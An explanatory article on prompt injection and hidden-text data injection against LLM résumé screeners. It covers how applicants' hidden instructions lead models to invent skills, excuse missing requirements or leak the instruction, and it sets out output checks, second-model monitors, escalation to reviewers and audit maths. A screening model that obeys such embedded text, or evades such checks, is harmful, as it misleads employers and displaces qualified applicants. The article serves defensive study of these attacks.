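# Output checks and human escalation after a successful prompt injection in automated hiring

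## How text in a résumé can change an automated hiring verdict

Automated résumé screening uses software to sort job applications, either before a recruiter reads them or in place of a recruiter. Older screening programs count keywords and years of experience. Many newer ones pass the résumé to a large language model (LLM) with a request to assess how well the applicant fits the job. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to written requests. Its verdict on an applicant can be a score, a rank, or a decision to shortlist or reject.

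Some applicants try to change that verdict by adding text to their résumés that is meant for the model rather than the recruiter. Prompt injection is text that a model obeys as an instruction, even though it is part of the material the model has to judge. Employers can try to keep such text from reaching the model or teach the model to ignore it. If that fails, two controls remain before the verdict takes effect: an automatic check on the model's output and a rule that sends suspicious verdicts to a person.

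### From uploaded file to hiring decision

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a reference design for an LLM screening system, and most real systems have some version of its stages. Suppose an applicant for a software job uploads a résumé as a PDF. A program first extracts the text and discards most of the layout. Screening systems typically then sort the text into fields such as skills, experience and education (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*). Next, the system combines the employer's screening rules, the job description and the résumé into a prompt, the complete text that goes to the model. The model returns a verdict, and a recruiter or another program acts on it.

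Roy and colleagues tested six forms of verdict, including a shortlist-or-reject decision, a score from 0 to 100, a rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, and a ranking of four candidates. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) describes a labelling system under study at the job site Indeed. The system gives each of the employer's criteria a label from 0 to 4, where 0 means the résumé contains no evidence for that criterion.

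The form of the verdict affects how much influence it has. A shortlist decision can move an applicant forward with no further step. A score has no effect until the employer sets a cutoff. A rank places the applicant in a queue, and a low place can amount to rejection if the recruiter fills the interview list from the first thirty names and never opens the rest. The recruiter may therefore keep formal authority over every decision while the model's output determines which applications the recruiter considers.

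Applicants can manipulate the verdict through the two middle stages, text extraction and prompt assembly. Text extraction collects characters whether or not a reader could see them on the page. Prompt assembly then puts the applicant's words next to the employer's. In the crudest arrangement, which *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) uses as a baseline, the software appends the résumé to the employer's instructions without marking where the instructions end and the résumé begins.

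### Why a model can take evidence for an instruction

Ordinary software usually keeps commands and data apart. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

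An LLM has no equivalent boundary. It receives one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. The employer's rule and the applicant's sentence differ in wording and position, but both are tokens in that sequence. Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of the prompt, or label the résumé as untrusted. Both measures help, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction they try to impose, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it acts with the employer's authority, and someone without that authority can steer it.

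Hiring suits this attack unusually well because the person being assessed supplies the document and gains from a better result. The applicant controls the whole file, including its fonts, colours and metadata, and can make the changes with an ordinary PDF editor. Barach points out that a person may open the file, so the text has to survive extraction without being noticed on the page. The applicant also rarely knows which model the employer uses or how it assembles the prompt.

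Even a blind attempt at injection can work. Roy and colleagues inserted instructions at the top, middle or end of synthetic résumés. Some instructions directly asked for a favourable decision, some falsely claimed that a person in authority had approved an exception, and others tried to loosen the standard of evidence. When the prompt included no protection, three of the four models tested often followed the instructions.

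### Prompt injection, data injection and hidden text

Not all manipulation of this sort contains an instruction. Data injection is the hiding of false or padded qualifications in a document so that software counts them. An applicant might put a list of programming tools that he has never used in white type beneath his last job. The list asks nothing of the model. It simply becomes part of the evidence, and if the system sorts résumés into fields before scoring them, it may land in the skills field beside the genuine entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes data injection the more reliable method, since a stray instruction may drop out during sorting while a stray skill fits neatly. It was also far more common than prompt injection in the résumés they examined. (Their own vocabulary is different: they use "prompt injection" for both practices and "instruction injection" for the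 kind that contains a command.)

Hidden text is text that software extracts from a file but a person looking at the page does not see. Applicants can match its colour to the background, shrink it to one point or less, place it outside the page's edges, or put it beneath another layer. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, a 2026 guide for employers from a US law firm, adds the file's metadata to these hiding places. Whether text is hidden is a separate question from whether it contains an instruction, and the two combine as follows.

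| | Hidden from a reader | Visible on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Text addressed to the model | A white line asking the software for a favourable result: prompt injection | The same line in black type: still prompt injection, but a recruiter can spot it |
| Text claiming qualifications | A white list of tools the applicant has never used: data injection | The same list in the skills section: an ordinary false claim |

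Text in a résumé can raise an applicant's rank without instructing the model or adding a qualification. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested a sentence of bare praise as well as a direct command, and the praise raised some applicants' ranks. An applicant can also divide an instruction into parts. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks, includes a scenario in which the injected text is split across a résumé and the pieces take effect only in combination.

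Hidden text in a résumé does not prove that the applicant had bad intent. Zhang and colleagues found watermark fragments left by file converters and decorative text that happened to match its background. Akdemir and Levy also raise the possibility that a third-party résumé tool may have added an instruction without the applicant's permission.

### When an injection counts as successful

A prompt injection succeeds when it changes the verdict a résumé would otherwise get, that is, when *V(r\*) ≠ V(r)*, where *r* is the résumé without the injected text, *r\** is the same résumé with it, and *V* is the verdict. Finding injected text does not establish that the injection succeeded, because the text may have had no effect on the model, or the applicant may have been shortlisted without it.

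Researchers make this comparison in different ways. Baxi and colleagues subtract an applicant's rank with the injection from the rank without it, so a move from eighth place to third is a gain of five. Barach counts an injection as successful if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100 or the verdict improves to the most favourable category. He also counts any case in which the model followed the injected instruction. This is looser than a test based only on outcomes, because a model can follow an instruction to advance an applicant it would have advanced anyway.

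If the verdict is a score, a rise from 60 to 70 changes the verdict, but it changes what happens to the applicant only if the employer's cutoff lies between those numbers. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score that best reproduced each model's own shortlist decisions and got values from 53 to 73. The same ten-point rise could therefore change the outcome with one model but not with another.

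A model's verdict on the same résumé can also vary between runs. Roy and colleagues sent each résumé to each model 20 times because repeated calls did not always agree, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Akdemir and Levy had to recompute their baseline for every experiment for the same reason. A fair comparison therefore uses rates rather than single answers. Suppose a model shortlists the clean résumé in 6 runs out of 20 and the injected version in 18. The injection has raised the chance of a shortlist from 30% to 90%, and at least two in three of the injected version's shortlistings would not have happened with the clean résumé, though no one can tell which ones.

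An experimenter can make this comparison because they wrote the injected text and can remove it. An employer normally has one file and one verdict, and does not know whether the file is *r* or *r\**. To get the second verdict, the employer would have to find the injected text and remove it, but if the system had found that text, it could have removed it before the résumé reached the model. An employer could strip all hidden text from every résumé and score each one before and after, but visible injections would remain, and random variation would produce some differences between the two scores even for honest applicants.

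Rankings are harder still, because a résumé's place depends on the other résumés in the pool and even on their order. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it was presented second.

Missing verdicts also limit research on real applications. Zhang and colleagues had nearly 200,000 résumés from the recruiting-software company hireEZ, but no record of the hiring decisions that followed. For ethical reasons, they chose not to test attacks on live systems. They could therefore count attempted attacks but not determine whether any of them changed a verdict.

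### Four layers of defence

Employers can put four layers of defence between the résumé upload and the hiring decision. Input cleaning removes or exposes suspicious text before the model receives it, for example by deleting text that a reader could not see on the page. Separating instructions from data means marking where the résumé begins and ends in the prompt and instructing the model to treat everything in between only as evidence. An output guardrail automatically checks the model's verdict, its stated reasons or both before they are used. In human review, a person examines any suspicious verdict, and an escalation rule holds the case until that person decides.

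The first two layers, cleaning and separation, stop many attacks, but experiments don't justify relying on them alone. In Barach's tests, a full set of cleaning steps still let 16.7% of attacks through, mostly because a filter built around known phrases misses paraphrased instructions. Separation alone stopped every attack because Barach programmed his simulated screening model to ignore any instruction inside the marked region. He acknowledges that a real model would follow the marks only in part.

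Tests on real models support his view. Roy and colleagues report that marking off the résumé can cut compliance with embedded instructions from about 96% to below 6%, but one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, kept complying when a marker replaced every space in the résumé. Akdemir and Levy tried ten injected texts on five OpenAI models. With the best prompt design for each model, four of the five resisted all ten texts, but two still worked on the smallest model, gpt-4.1-nano.

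Even the clean results need some caution, because Akdemir and Levy counted an attack as successful only if it produced a statistically significant fall in the share of 0 labels across 485 criteria. If about a third of the labels were initially 0, as in their full dataset, a fall of less than roughly five percentage points, or some two dozen labels, would not count. A fall just below that threshold would still be enough to matter to the applicants concerned.

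Anything these layers miss reaches the verdict, leaving the output guardrail and human review as the last checks before the employer's process advances or rejects the applicant. When those checks must happen depends on the system. If a reject verdict triggers an automatic email, any check has to happen between the verdict and the email. If the verdict only sets a place in a queue, there may be no clear moment of rejection, and a check has to happen before the recruiter starts working down the list. Mintz calls meaningful human review the most important single safeguard. That is a lawyer's advice rather than a measured result, and it assumes that the suspicious case reaches the reviewer before the decision is made.

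### The two harms

The more obvious harm is that an unqualified applicant advances, and the employer wastes an interview or, if nobody notices later, makes a bad hire. Roy and colleagues' experiments included instructions to treat missing mandatory qualifications as met or waived.

The other harm falls on a qualified applicant displaced by the one whose résumé contains the injection. Suppose an employer interviews the top five applicants and an injection lifts someone from eighth place to second. The applicant who was fifth drops to sixth and loses an interview. If the employer instead advances everyone above a fixed score, nobody is displaced at this stage, but someone may be later if interviews are limited. The displaced applicant's own file contains nothing suspicious, so checking applications one at a time gives no reason to flag it. The employer can undo this harm only by catching the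 verdict on the manipulated application.

Baxi and colleagues had two models rank pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. Half of the résumés listed ten years of experience and half listed five. When one of the five-year résumés contained a direct command, it rose by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. All the applicants met the job's five-year minimum, so the experiment shows weaker candidates passing stronger ones but does not show whether unqualified candidates would get through. Newer models have since replaced the two that were tested.

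The advantage was greatest when few applicants used injected text and the candidates were otherwise alike. Among equally experienced applicants, the advantage shrank towards zero once about 80% of the résumés contained injected text. Real applicant pools are much closer to the first case if Zhang and colleagues' estimate that about one résumé in a hundred contains such text is roughly right.

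## How output checks and escalation to a reviewer work

An employer usually cannot tell what verdict a résumé would have received without the injected text, so an output guardrail looks for indirect signs of manipulation, such as a verdict that contradicts its own reasons or a claimed skill that appears nowhere on the page. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, 2025) describes output guardrails more generally as validating and refining a model's responses before delivery.

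*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes two general-purpose tools for checking outputs: NeMo Guardrails, which applies a developer's own rules to inputs and outputs, and Llama Guard, which sorts outputs into categories of harm. A filter for harmful content is unlikely to flag a polite recommendation to interview someone, so a hiring system also needs checks based on the requirements of the job.

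### One applicant and three possible outputs

Suppose a distribution company is hiring a stock analyst. It requires a degree, two years of work with stock data, SQL (the standard language for querying databases) and Tableau (a program for making charts). It shortlists only applicants who meet all four requirements. Carla has the degree and the experience but has never used SQL or Tableau. Her résumé contains a hidden instruction to give a favourable result, and the screening model follows it.

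For each applicant, the model marks every requirement "present" or "absent" and returns a score from 0 to 100, a short reason and a verdict. The hidden line gets Carla a "shortlist" verdict, but the rest of the output can vary.

Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, obtained three kinds of output when he hid instructions in the CV of an unqualified applicant for a data science job. The applicant had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Wirth tested two versions of the model Qwen 3 30B, one of which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Given a simple instruction, the standard version credited the applicant with skills he lacked. The reasoning version invented no skills but argued that a native German speaker would fit in well at an office in Mannheim. Given a more complicated instruction, the reasoning version wrote that the applicant's basic SQL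 was "reframed as" something more impressive, which exposed part of the instruction. Wirth reports individual outputs from one model family, so his results don't show how often each kind occurs.

Carla's output could take the same three forms:

| Form of output | SQL | Tableau | Stated reason | Score and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented skills | Present | Present | She uses both in her current job | 88, shortlist |
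| Excused gaps | Absent | Absent | Her knowledge of the local market outweighs the gaps | 88, shortlist |
| Leaked instruction | Absent | Absent | The text mentions presenting her gaps as strengths | 88, shortlist |

### Checking the format and the stated reasons

In the simplest check, a program confirms that the output has the right form: the verdict is one of the permitted words, the score is between 0 and 100, and every requirement has a finding. All three of Carla's possible outputs pass, because "shortlist" and 88 are valid answers for any applicant. Akdemir and Levy used an OpenAI feature that forces every response into a fixed structure, and the attack still succeeded in 317 of their 1,200 experiments.

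A format check is still useful. A guide from the software company Red Hat recommends fixed formats partly because they let other programs validate the output, and several of the checks below need a separate finding for each requirement. The format check also catches missing answers. In Akdemir and Levy's tests, the model o4-mini sometimes refused to produce an output when the prompt warned that the résumé contained an attack. The system should rerun these cases or send them to a person, because treating a missing answer as a rejection would penalise the applicant for a technical failure.

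The second check searches the model's stated reasons for traces of the injected instruction, so it cannot be used if the model returns only a score. A program can look for references to instructions, for approvals or waivers that the employer never gave, and for wording copied from a part of the résumé that does not describe a qualification. This would catch the leaked instruction but miss the invented skills and the excused gaps, because the reasons given for those read like an ordinary recommendation.

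In Wirth's tests, the leak appeared only with the complicated instruction. A short, simple request, which is the easiest kind to write, may therefore leave no trace. The check can also raise false alarms, for example if an honest applicant's last job was writing instructions for language models.

### Checking the evidence and the employer's rule

The third check requires the model to support every "present" finding with a quote from the résumé. A program then searches for that quote in the text a person could see on the page. The system can get this visible text by turning the page into an image and applying optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into text. Ordinary text extraction would not work because it would include the hidden line.

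If the model has invented Carla's SQL and Tableau skills, it must quote either nothing or a passage the program cannot find. The check also catches many data injections, because a hidden list of tools is in the file but not in the image. It does not catch a false claim written in ordinary visible text.

Finding a passage does not show that it supports the claim. Wirth's applicant listed basic SQL on his CV, and the standard model inflated this into active work with the language. A search for "SQL" would have found the entry. A search can also miss a passage that supports a claim. For example, an applicant who wrote queries for an Oracle database has probably used SQL without naming it. An employer could ask a second model to judge whether each passage supports its claim, but injected text might mislead that model too.

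The output with excused gaps passes the evidence check because it doesn't claim either missing skill. It fails the fourth check, which tests for consistency. A program ignores the model's verdict and applies the employer's rule to the findings. If *f* is 1 for a requirement that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the rule shortlists an applicant only when

*f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ = 1*.

In the excused-gaps case, Carla's findings give 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0, which means rejection. The model's verdict was "shortlist", so the program flags the case. The leaked-instruction case fails the consistency check in the same way. The invented-skills case passes it because all four findings are 1 and the verdict agrees with them. The evidence and consistency checks therefore cover each other's main weaknesses. To pass both, an injection has to change the findings and also lead the model to visible passages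 that seem to support them.

The program could also replace the model's verdict with the recomputed one. Documentation from the workflow-software company Temporal, updated in August 2026, describes a similar arrangement for moderating online content. Fixed rules override the model in clear cases, and the system keeps the model's original reasoning for later audit. In hiring, this would prevent the model from excusing a missing requirement. The mismatch would still be worth flagging, since it suggests something other than the findings influenced the verdict. Roy and colleagues found new problems in the justification for all 93 verdicts that their attacks reversed, although that total includes attacks made through unauthorised requests from staff as well as through text in résumés.

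Recomputing the rule does not correct wrong findings, which are common even without an attack. When Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for required qualifications, models detected from 26% (MiniMax-M3) to 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the removals. A model that misses a removal reports a false "present", and the program applies the rule to it as if it were true.

Some employers may have only a score and a shortlist decision to compare. Here too, disagreement often has a cause other than manipulation. Roy and colleagues found that even the best-fitting score cutoff for each model predicted its shortlist decisions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on shortlisted and rejected résumés) of between 78.4% and 98.7%. For the models at the lower end, this check would flag many unmanipulated verdicts.

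Authorised exceptions can also look like manipulation. If an administrator waives the Tableau requirement for Carla, the verdict may legitimately differ from the findings. Roy and colleagues recommend recording a waiver separately from a finding that the applicant has the qualification. The program can then take the waiver into account without making it look as though Carla knows Tableau.

### Comparing the verdict with other scores

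The fifth check obtains a second score, either from another model or from the same model after input cleaning. If *s₁* is the original score, *s₂* is the second score and *m* is the employer's margin, the program flags the verdict when

*s₁ − s₂ > m*.

If Carla's second score is 45 and the margin is 20, the gap of 43 triggers a flag. The check works even when her findings, reasons and verdict all agree. It fails if the hidden line also raises the second score. Cleaning the text helps only if it removes the injection, so the same request in black type could raise both scores.

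The choice of the second model matters a great deal. Across the same injected texts and prompt designs, Akdemir and Levy's attacks succeeded in 0.8% of tests on o4-mini and 52.1% on gpt-4.1-mini. A resistant second model could therefore expose many attacks that succeed on a weaker first model. Cost may be why an employer doesn't use the resistant model for the first score.

Setting the margin is difficult because models use the scale differently. The cutoffs that Roy and colleagues calculated differed by as much as 20 points between models, so a gap of that size may have nothing to do with the applicant. An employer can measure the usual gap on résumés known to be clean and subtract it, but individual scores will still vary. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé at 55 under one name and 78 under another. With a margin wide enough to allow for that difference,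 the check would also miss an injection that added 15 points, even if those points carried the applicant over the cutoff.

The sixth check compares the score with a statistical baseline, such as one from a simple formula that predicts the score from a few facts like years of experience and the number of requirements met. Suppose the formula predicts 50 for applicants like Carla, and honest applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points around the prediction. Carla's 88 is 38 points above the prediction, or about 3.2 standard deviations, which is unusual enough to flag.

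A formula cannot follow an instruction, but data injection can still mislead it. If it counts keywords in the extracted text, a hidden list of tools will raise both its prediction and the LLM's score. The baseline also tends to flag the people an LLM is supposed to help an employer find, such as a career changer who may deserve a high score for experience that the formula doesn't recognise.

The employer can also compare an applicant with the rest of the batch, but the order of the résumés can affect the result. When Roy and colleagues asked models to choose among four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last. The employer would have to repeat the comparison in several orders to separate the effect of manipulation from that of position. If many applicants used injected text, the batch would also be a poor standard of comparison.

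Another option is to compare the whole batch with expert judgments. Das Antar and colleagues do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and résumé quality is one of their test cases. They use it to select guardrails and do not cover attacks. This comparison would be a weak detector of prompt injection. If one résumé in a hundred contains injected text, those résumés can raise the share of shortlisted applicants by at most one percentage point. Even a larger rise would not identify an individual applicant such as Carla.

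### When the model and its checker fail together

Several of these checks can use a second LLM, for example to judge whether a passage supports a claim. If that model reads the same extracted text, Carla's hidden line enters its prompt too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes the general difficulty for guardrails, which have to preserve the authority of the intended instructions even though the material being processed can influence the processing. An LLM checker that processes the same material has this difficulty too.

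Suppose 10% of injections fool the screening model and 10% fool the checker. If the two failures are independent, only 1% of injections fool both. If the same injections work on both models, the figure is 10%, and the checker has added no protection. In general,

*P(both fail) = P(screener fails) × P(checker fails, given that the screener has failed)*.

To estimate the last term, the employer needs to test the checker on injections that have already fooled the screening model, not on a general set of attacks.

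*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) examines how much defences depend on the model's own resistance to attack, using a simulation of AI agents that use software tools. As the simulated model went from very resistant to very susceptible, the success rate of attacks against a guardrail rose from 2.2% to 98.2%. Against a defence that used a monitor with fixed rules, it rose only from 0.5% to 7.7%. These rates depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not estimates for hiring, but they illustrate the value of a check that does not rely on the model's resistance. The quality of the fixed rules also matters. A monitor with simple checks would have admitted 18 of 33 effective attack variants, compared with 6 for a stricter version.

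A check is least independent when the screening model checks itself. In half of their experiments, Akdemir and Levy added a yes-or-no field in which the model had to report whether the résumé contained an injection attempt. With one prompt design that contained no warning, attack success was 54% without the field and 34% with it. With another, it was 50% without the field and 54% with it. These rates are based on the labels the model gave applicants and don't measure the accuracy of its yes-or-no answers.

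Changing what the checker receives can make its failures less similar to the screening model's, but each option removes useful information.

| What the checker uses | What this keeps out | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Structured fields only, such as findings and dates | Sentences addressed to a model | Context, and the means to tell whether a field is true |
| An image of the page | Text that a person could not see | Accuracy when the image is hard to read; visible injections remain |
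| The verdict and reasons only | Most of the résumé | The evidence needed to test the reasons |
| Fixed code with no LLM | The ability of text to act as an instruction | Recognition of equivalent wording and unusual careers |

The first option has worked well in other settings. Red Hat describes a design called CaMeL, in which a quarantined model with no access to tools turns untrusted documents into fixed fields. According to Red Hat, CaMeL stopped between 67% and 100% of injections in AgentDojo, a set of tests for tool-using agents. Attackers in those tests typically want the agent to take an unauthorised action, which is hard to request through a fixed field. In hiring, the applicant may need only a false "present", which is a valid field value. Structured fields can therefore stop Carla's résumé from instructing the checker, but the checker may still receive false information about her.

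Some checkers receive only the screening model's verdict and reasons. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that such an external filter examines the response after the attack has already succeeded, with limited information about how. The paper looks for better signals inside the model, but an employer that buys access to a model over the internet usually cannot inspect them. If the screening model quotes the hidden line in its reasons, the injection can also reach the checker.

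Red Hat suggests that a second model acting as a critic could respond to a flagged output by blocking it, revising it, sending it to a person or returning it to the first model for correction. Returning it is risky after a prompt injection, because the first model would read the hidden line again. It might then change Carla's missing skills to "present", which would remove the contradiction that triggered the flag.

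### Holding the verdict for a person

In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy (2025) advised programmers to "keep the AI on the leash" by working in small steps. He said that a model can produce a thousand lines of code instantly, but a person still has to verify them. Latent Space's recap of the talk lists a tight leash as a way to improve what the AI produces, separately from ways to make verification easier. An escalation rule can also be called a leash, but the best-known uses of the word in AI, such as these, mean something else.

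*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses "leash" to describe regulation, arguing that governments should require companies to manage AI risks flexibly, with continuing human oversight, rather than impose fixed technical rules. The paper contrasts a roadside guardrail, which works with nobody present, with a leash, which protects people only if someone keeps hold of it. Neither source uses "leash" to mean a rule that holds a single suspicious verdict for review, so the word is only an informal label for an escalation rule.

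When a check flags Carla's application, the system first marks it as awaiting review and holds any action that depends on the verdict, including automatic emails and interview invitations. The hold has to cover rejections as well as shortlistings. In a ranked list, Carla's place also affects the people below her, so the recruiter should not treat the list as final until the review is complete.

The system then chooses a queue based on the problem. A recruiter who knows the job can resolve a disputed skill, but suspected hidden text should go to someone who can inspect the file. If the output is malformed, running the model again may be enough. Within each queue, it is better to order cases by hiring deadline than by the model's score, because the injection may have changed the score. The hiring-software company Paradox says its system has rules against manipulation and allows custom alerts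 that bring in a person, but this is the company's own description, not a test result.

The reviewer needs to see the original page beside the extracted text, with the differences highlighted, because Carla's hidden line is invisible on the page and looks like any other sentence in the extracted text. Karpathy similarly says that people can check code more quickly when additions and deletions appear in different colours. Roy and colleagues say that reviewers need to see the underlying evidence, know exactly what to verify and have the power to correct errors. In Carla's case, the reviewer could look for a passage supporting each of the four requirements and record when there is none. This is much more demanding than judging whether the verdict looks reasonable.

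The reviewer should make this judgment before seeing the model's verdict, to reduce automation bias. Wirth's cultural-fit argument was plausible and used true facts about the applicant, so a reviewer who read it first might have accepted it. The reviewer can first view the original page and record the four findings. Once these are saved, the screen can add the extracted text and then the model's output. This order also makes the reviewer less likely to overlook Carla's genuine experience out of annoyance at the hidden line.

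Next, the system records the outcome. The record should include the model's original verdict and reasons, the check that flagged them, the reviewer's findings, the final decision and any authorised exception. If the reviewer finds injected text, someone can run the screening model several times each with and without that text. This comparison, which the employer lacked at the start, shows whether the injection succeeded. The record should keep that question separate from any judgment about Carla's intent. Where an injection may have an innocent explanation, Akdemir and Levy prefer to make the attack fail rather than deny service to the applicant.

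The employer also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the case in time. Releasing the model's verdict would let Carla advance because the reviewers were busy, and would make the control weakest when there were the most applications. Automatically rejecting all unreviewed applicants would stop her, but would also reject honest applicants flagged by mistake. A safer default is to discard the verdict and move the application to a queue for ordinary human screening. If the employer fills every interview place before that screening happens, applicants in the queue are effectively rejected, so it may need to delay the final list or keep some places open.

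Naming a reviewer does not guarantee a proper review. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the street. The person responsible for monitoring the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. An employer can at least log when a reviewer opened each file and which findings they entered, so that an expired deadline or a quick click doesn't count as a completed review.

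### Auditing verdicts that no check flagged

An employer that reviews only flagged cases can measure how often the flags are right, but not how many successful injections the checks missed. Suppose the checks flag 300 of 10,000 verdicts, and reviewers confirm that injections changed 60 of those 300. Precision is 20%, but the catch rate is unknown because the other 9,700 verdicts might contain no successful injections or several hundred.

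To estimate the misses, the employer has to review a random sample of the unflagged verdicts. If a sample of 500 contains two successful injections, the estimate for all 9,700 is

*(2 ÷ 500) × 9,700 ≈ 39*.

The estimated catch rate is then 60 ÷ (60 + 39), or about 61%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 139 missed injections, which corresponds to a catch rate of 30% to 93%. A sample of 2,000 with eight successful injections would give the same central estimate and narrow the range to about 44% to 78%. If a sample of 500 contained no successful injections, the full set could still plausibly contain as many as 58.

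The employer can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling shortlisted applicants more heavily, because successful injections should be more common among them. It must then estimate the misses in each group separately and add the results. If a group contains *N* unflagged verdicts and a sample of *n* includes *x* successful injections, the estimate for that group is *N × x ÷ n*. The employer must still sample some rejected applicants, because an injection can raise an applicant's score or rank without getting them shortlisted.

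Selection within each group has to be random, because reviewers who choose files that look suspicious will mostly find the kinds of manipulation they already recognise. Mixing the sampled cases into the ordinary review queue without labels prevents reviewers from assuming that every file contains an attack or that the audit files are safe. Reviewers need the original page and the extracted text for every case. They will still overlook some injections, so the estimated number of misses will be too low.

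An employer can measure part of the problem more cheaply by adding known injections to test résumés and counting how many the checks flag. Red Hat recommends repeating such tests whenever the prompts, models or rules change, and including paraphrased and indirect instructions. The resulting catch rate covers only the attacks in the test set, which may differ from those applicants use. A random audit can uncover methods that nobody thought to test, and the employer can then add them to the test set.

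## Calculating misses, false alarms and review hours

An employer choosing an output guardrail needs to know how many manipulated verdicts it would miss and how many hours of review it would create. Both depend on five quantities, shown here with values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of applications | 10,000 |
| *q* | Share of applications with a manipulated verdict | 0.0005 (5 cases) |
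| *s* | Catch rate: share of manipulated verdicts that the guardrail flags | 0.8 |
| *f* | False alarm rate: share of unmanipulated verdicts that it flags | 0.4%, 1% or 5% |
| *h* | Share of flagged manipulations that the reviewer recognises | 0.6 |

These values are assumptions, as is the time of six minutes per review. The value of *q* would be right if one résumé in a thousand contained an instruction to the model and half of those instructions worked. The rate of one in a thousand fits the counts by Zhang and colleagues.

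### From error rates to a review queue

Of the *N* applications, *Nq* have a manipulated verdict, and the guardrail flags a share *s* of them. It also flags a share *f* of the *N*(1 − *q*) unmanipulated verdicts. The review load is the sum:

*flags = N[sq + f(1 − q)]*.

Precision is the manipulated share of those flags. *N* cancels, which leaves

*precision = sq ÷ [sq + f(1 − q)]*.

A larger employer therefore has a longer queue but the same proportion of false alarms in it.

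To stop a manipulation, the guardrail has to flag it and the reviewer then has to recognise it. The probability of both is *sh*, so

*manipulations that get through = Nq(1 − sh)*.

The false alarm rate is not in this formula because false alarms add review work but do not directly let any manipulation through. The longer queue they create may still lower *h*.

With the example's values, the formulas give these results:

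| False alarm rate | Manipulated verdicts flagged | False alarms | Total flags | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 40 | 44 | 9% | 4 hours |
| 1% | 4 | 100 | 104 | 4% | 10 hours |
| 5% | 4 | 500 | 504 | 0.8% | 50 hours |

In every row, the reviewer recognises 60% of the four flagged manipulations, so the guardrail and reviewer together stop an average of 2.4 out of five. Perfecting the guardrail alone would raise that average to three, while perfecting the reviewer alone would raise it to four, so in this example the employer has more to gain from better review.

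Even at the lowest false alarm rate, where the guardrail clears 99.6% of unmanipulated verdicts, ten of every eleven flags are false alarms, because there are 1,999 unmanipulated verdicts for every manipulated one. Overlooking this imbalance is known as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recalls Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that detecting computer intrusions takes a low false alarm rate as well as a high catch rate, and adds that there is still no clear understanding of how low it has to be. In this example, *f* would have to fall to 0.04%, or one false alarm in 2,500 unmanipulated verdicts, for half the flags to be correct.

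### Which false alarm rates are realistic

The 0.4% rate comes from a controlled experiment, and tests in other settings suggest that a rate of 5% is not especially pessimistic. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested whether models could detect prompt injections in web pages, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false alarm rate of the frontier models, at 3.8% to 4.8%.

A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails. It flagged 30.1% of harmless text returned by software tools in one set of tests and 66.9% in another. An employer therefore has to measure *f* on its own screening outputs.

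Those detectors look for injections in the material a model reads. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for unusual responses instead, which is closer to an output guardrail. It did well in an initial test but had a false alarm rate of 92% on a realistic variety of inputs. Comparing each response only with normal responses to the same prompt cut the rate to 30%. The monitor caught 60% of attacks in which the model obeyed an instruction without leaving a trace in its output. With *f* = 30% and *s* = 0.6, the 10,000 applications in the example would produce about 3,000 flags, which would take about 300 hours to review, and only three of the flagged verdicts would be manipulated.

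A detector can also keep false alarms low by flagging very little. Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden manipulation, mostly data injection. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but its precision was 0.9%, which implies more than 9,000 flags. PromptArmor's precision was 58.3%, but it caught only seven and missed the other 93. At six minutes a flag, an employer would need over 900 hours to review DataSentinel's flags and just over an hour to review PromptArmor's.

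### If data injections also change verdicts

The example has only five manipulated verdicts because it leaves out data injections. If hidden text changed the verdicts on half of the 100 or so résumés that contain it, *q* would be 0.005 and there would be 50 manipulated verdicts.

With the other values unchanged, the guardrail would flag 40 of the 50. A false alarm rate of 0.4% would give about 80 flags, 50% precision and 8 hours of review. At 1%, there would be about 140 flags, 29% precision and 14 hours of review, and at 5%, about 538 flags, 7% precision and 54 hours. The tenfold increase in manipulations would add less than four hours of work, and false alarms would make up most of the load at the higher rates. The number of manipulations getting through would rise from 2.6 to 26.

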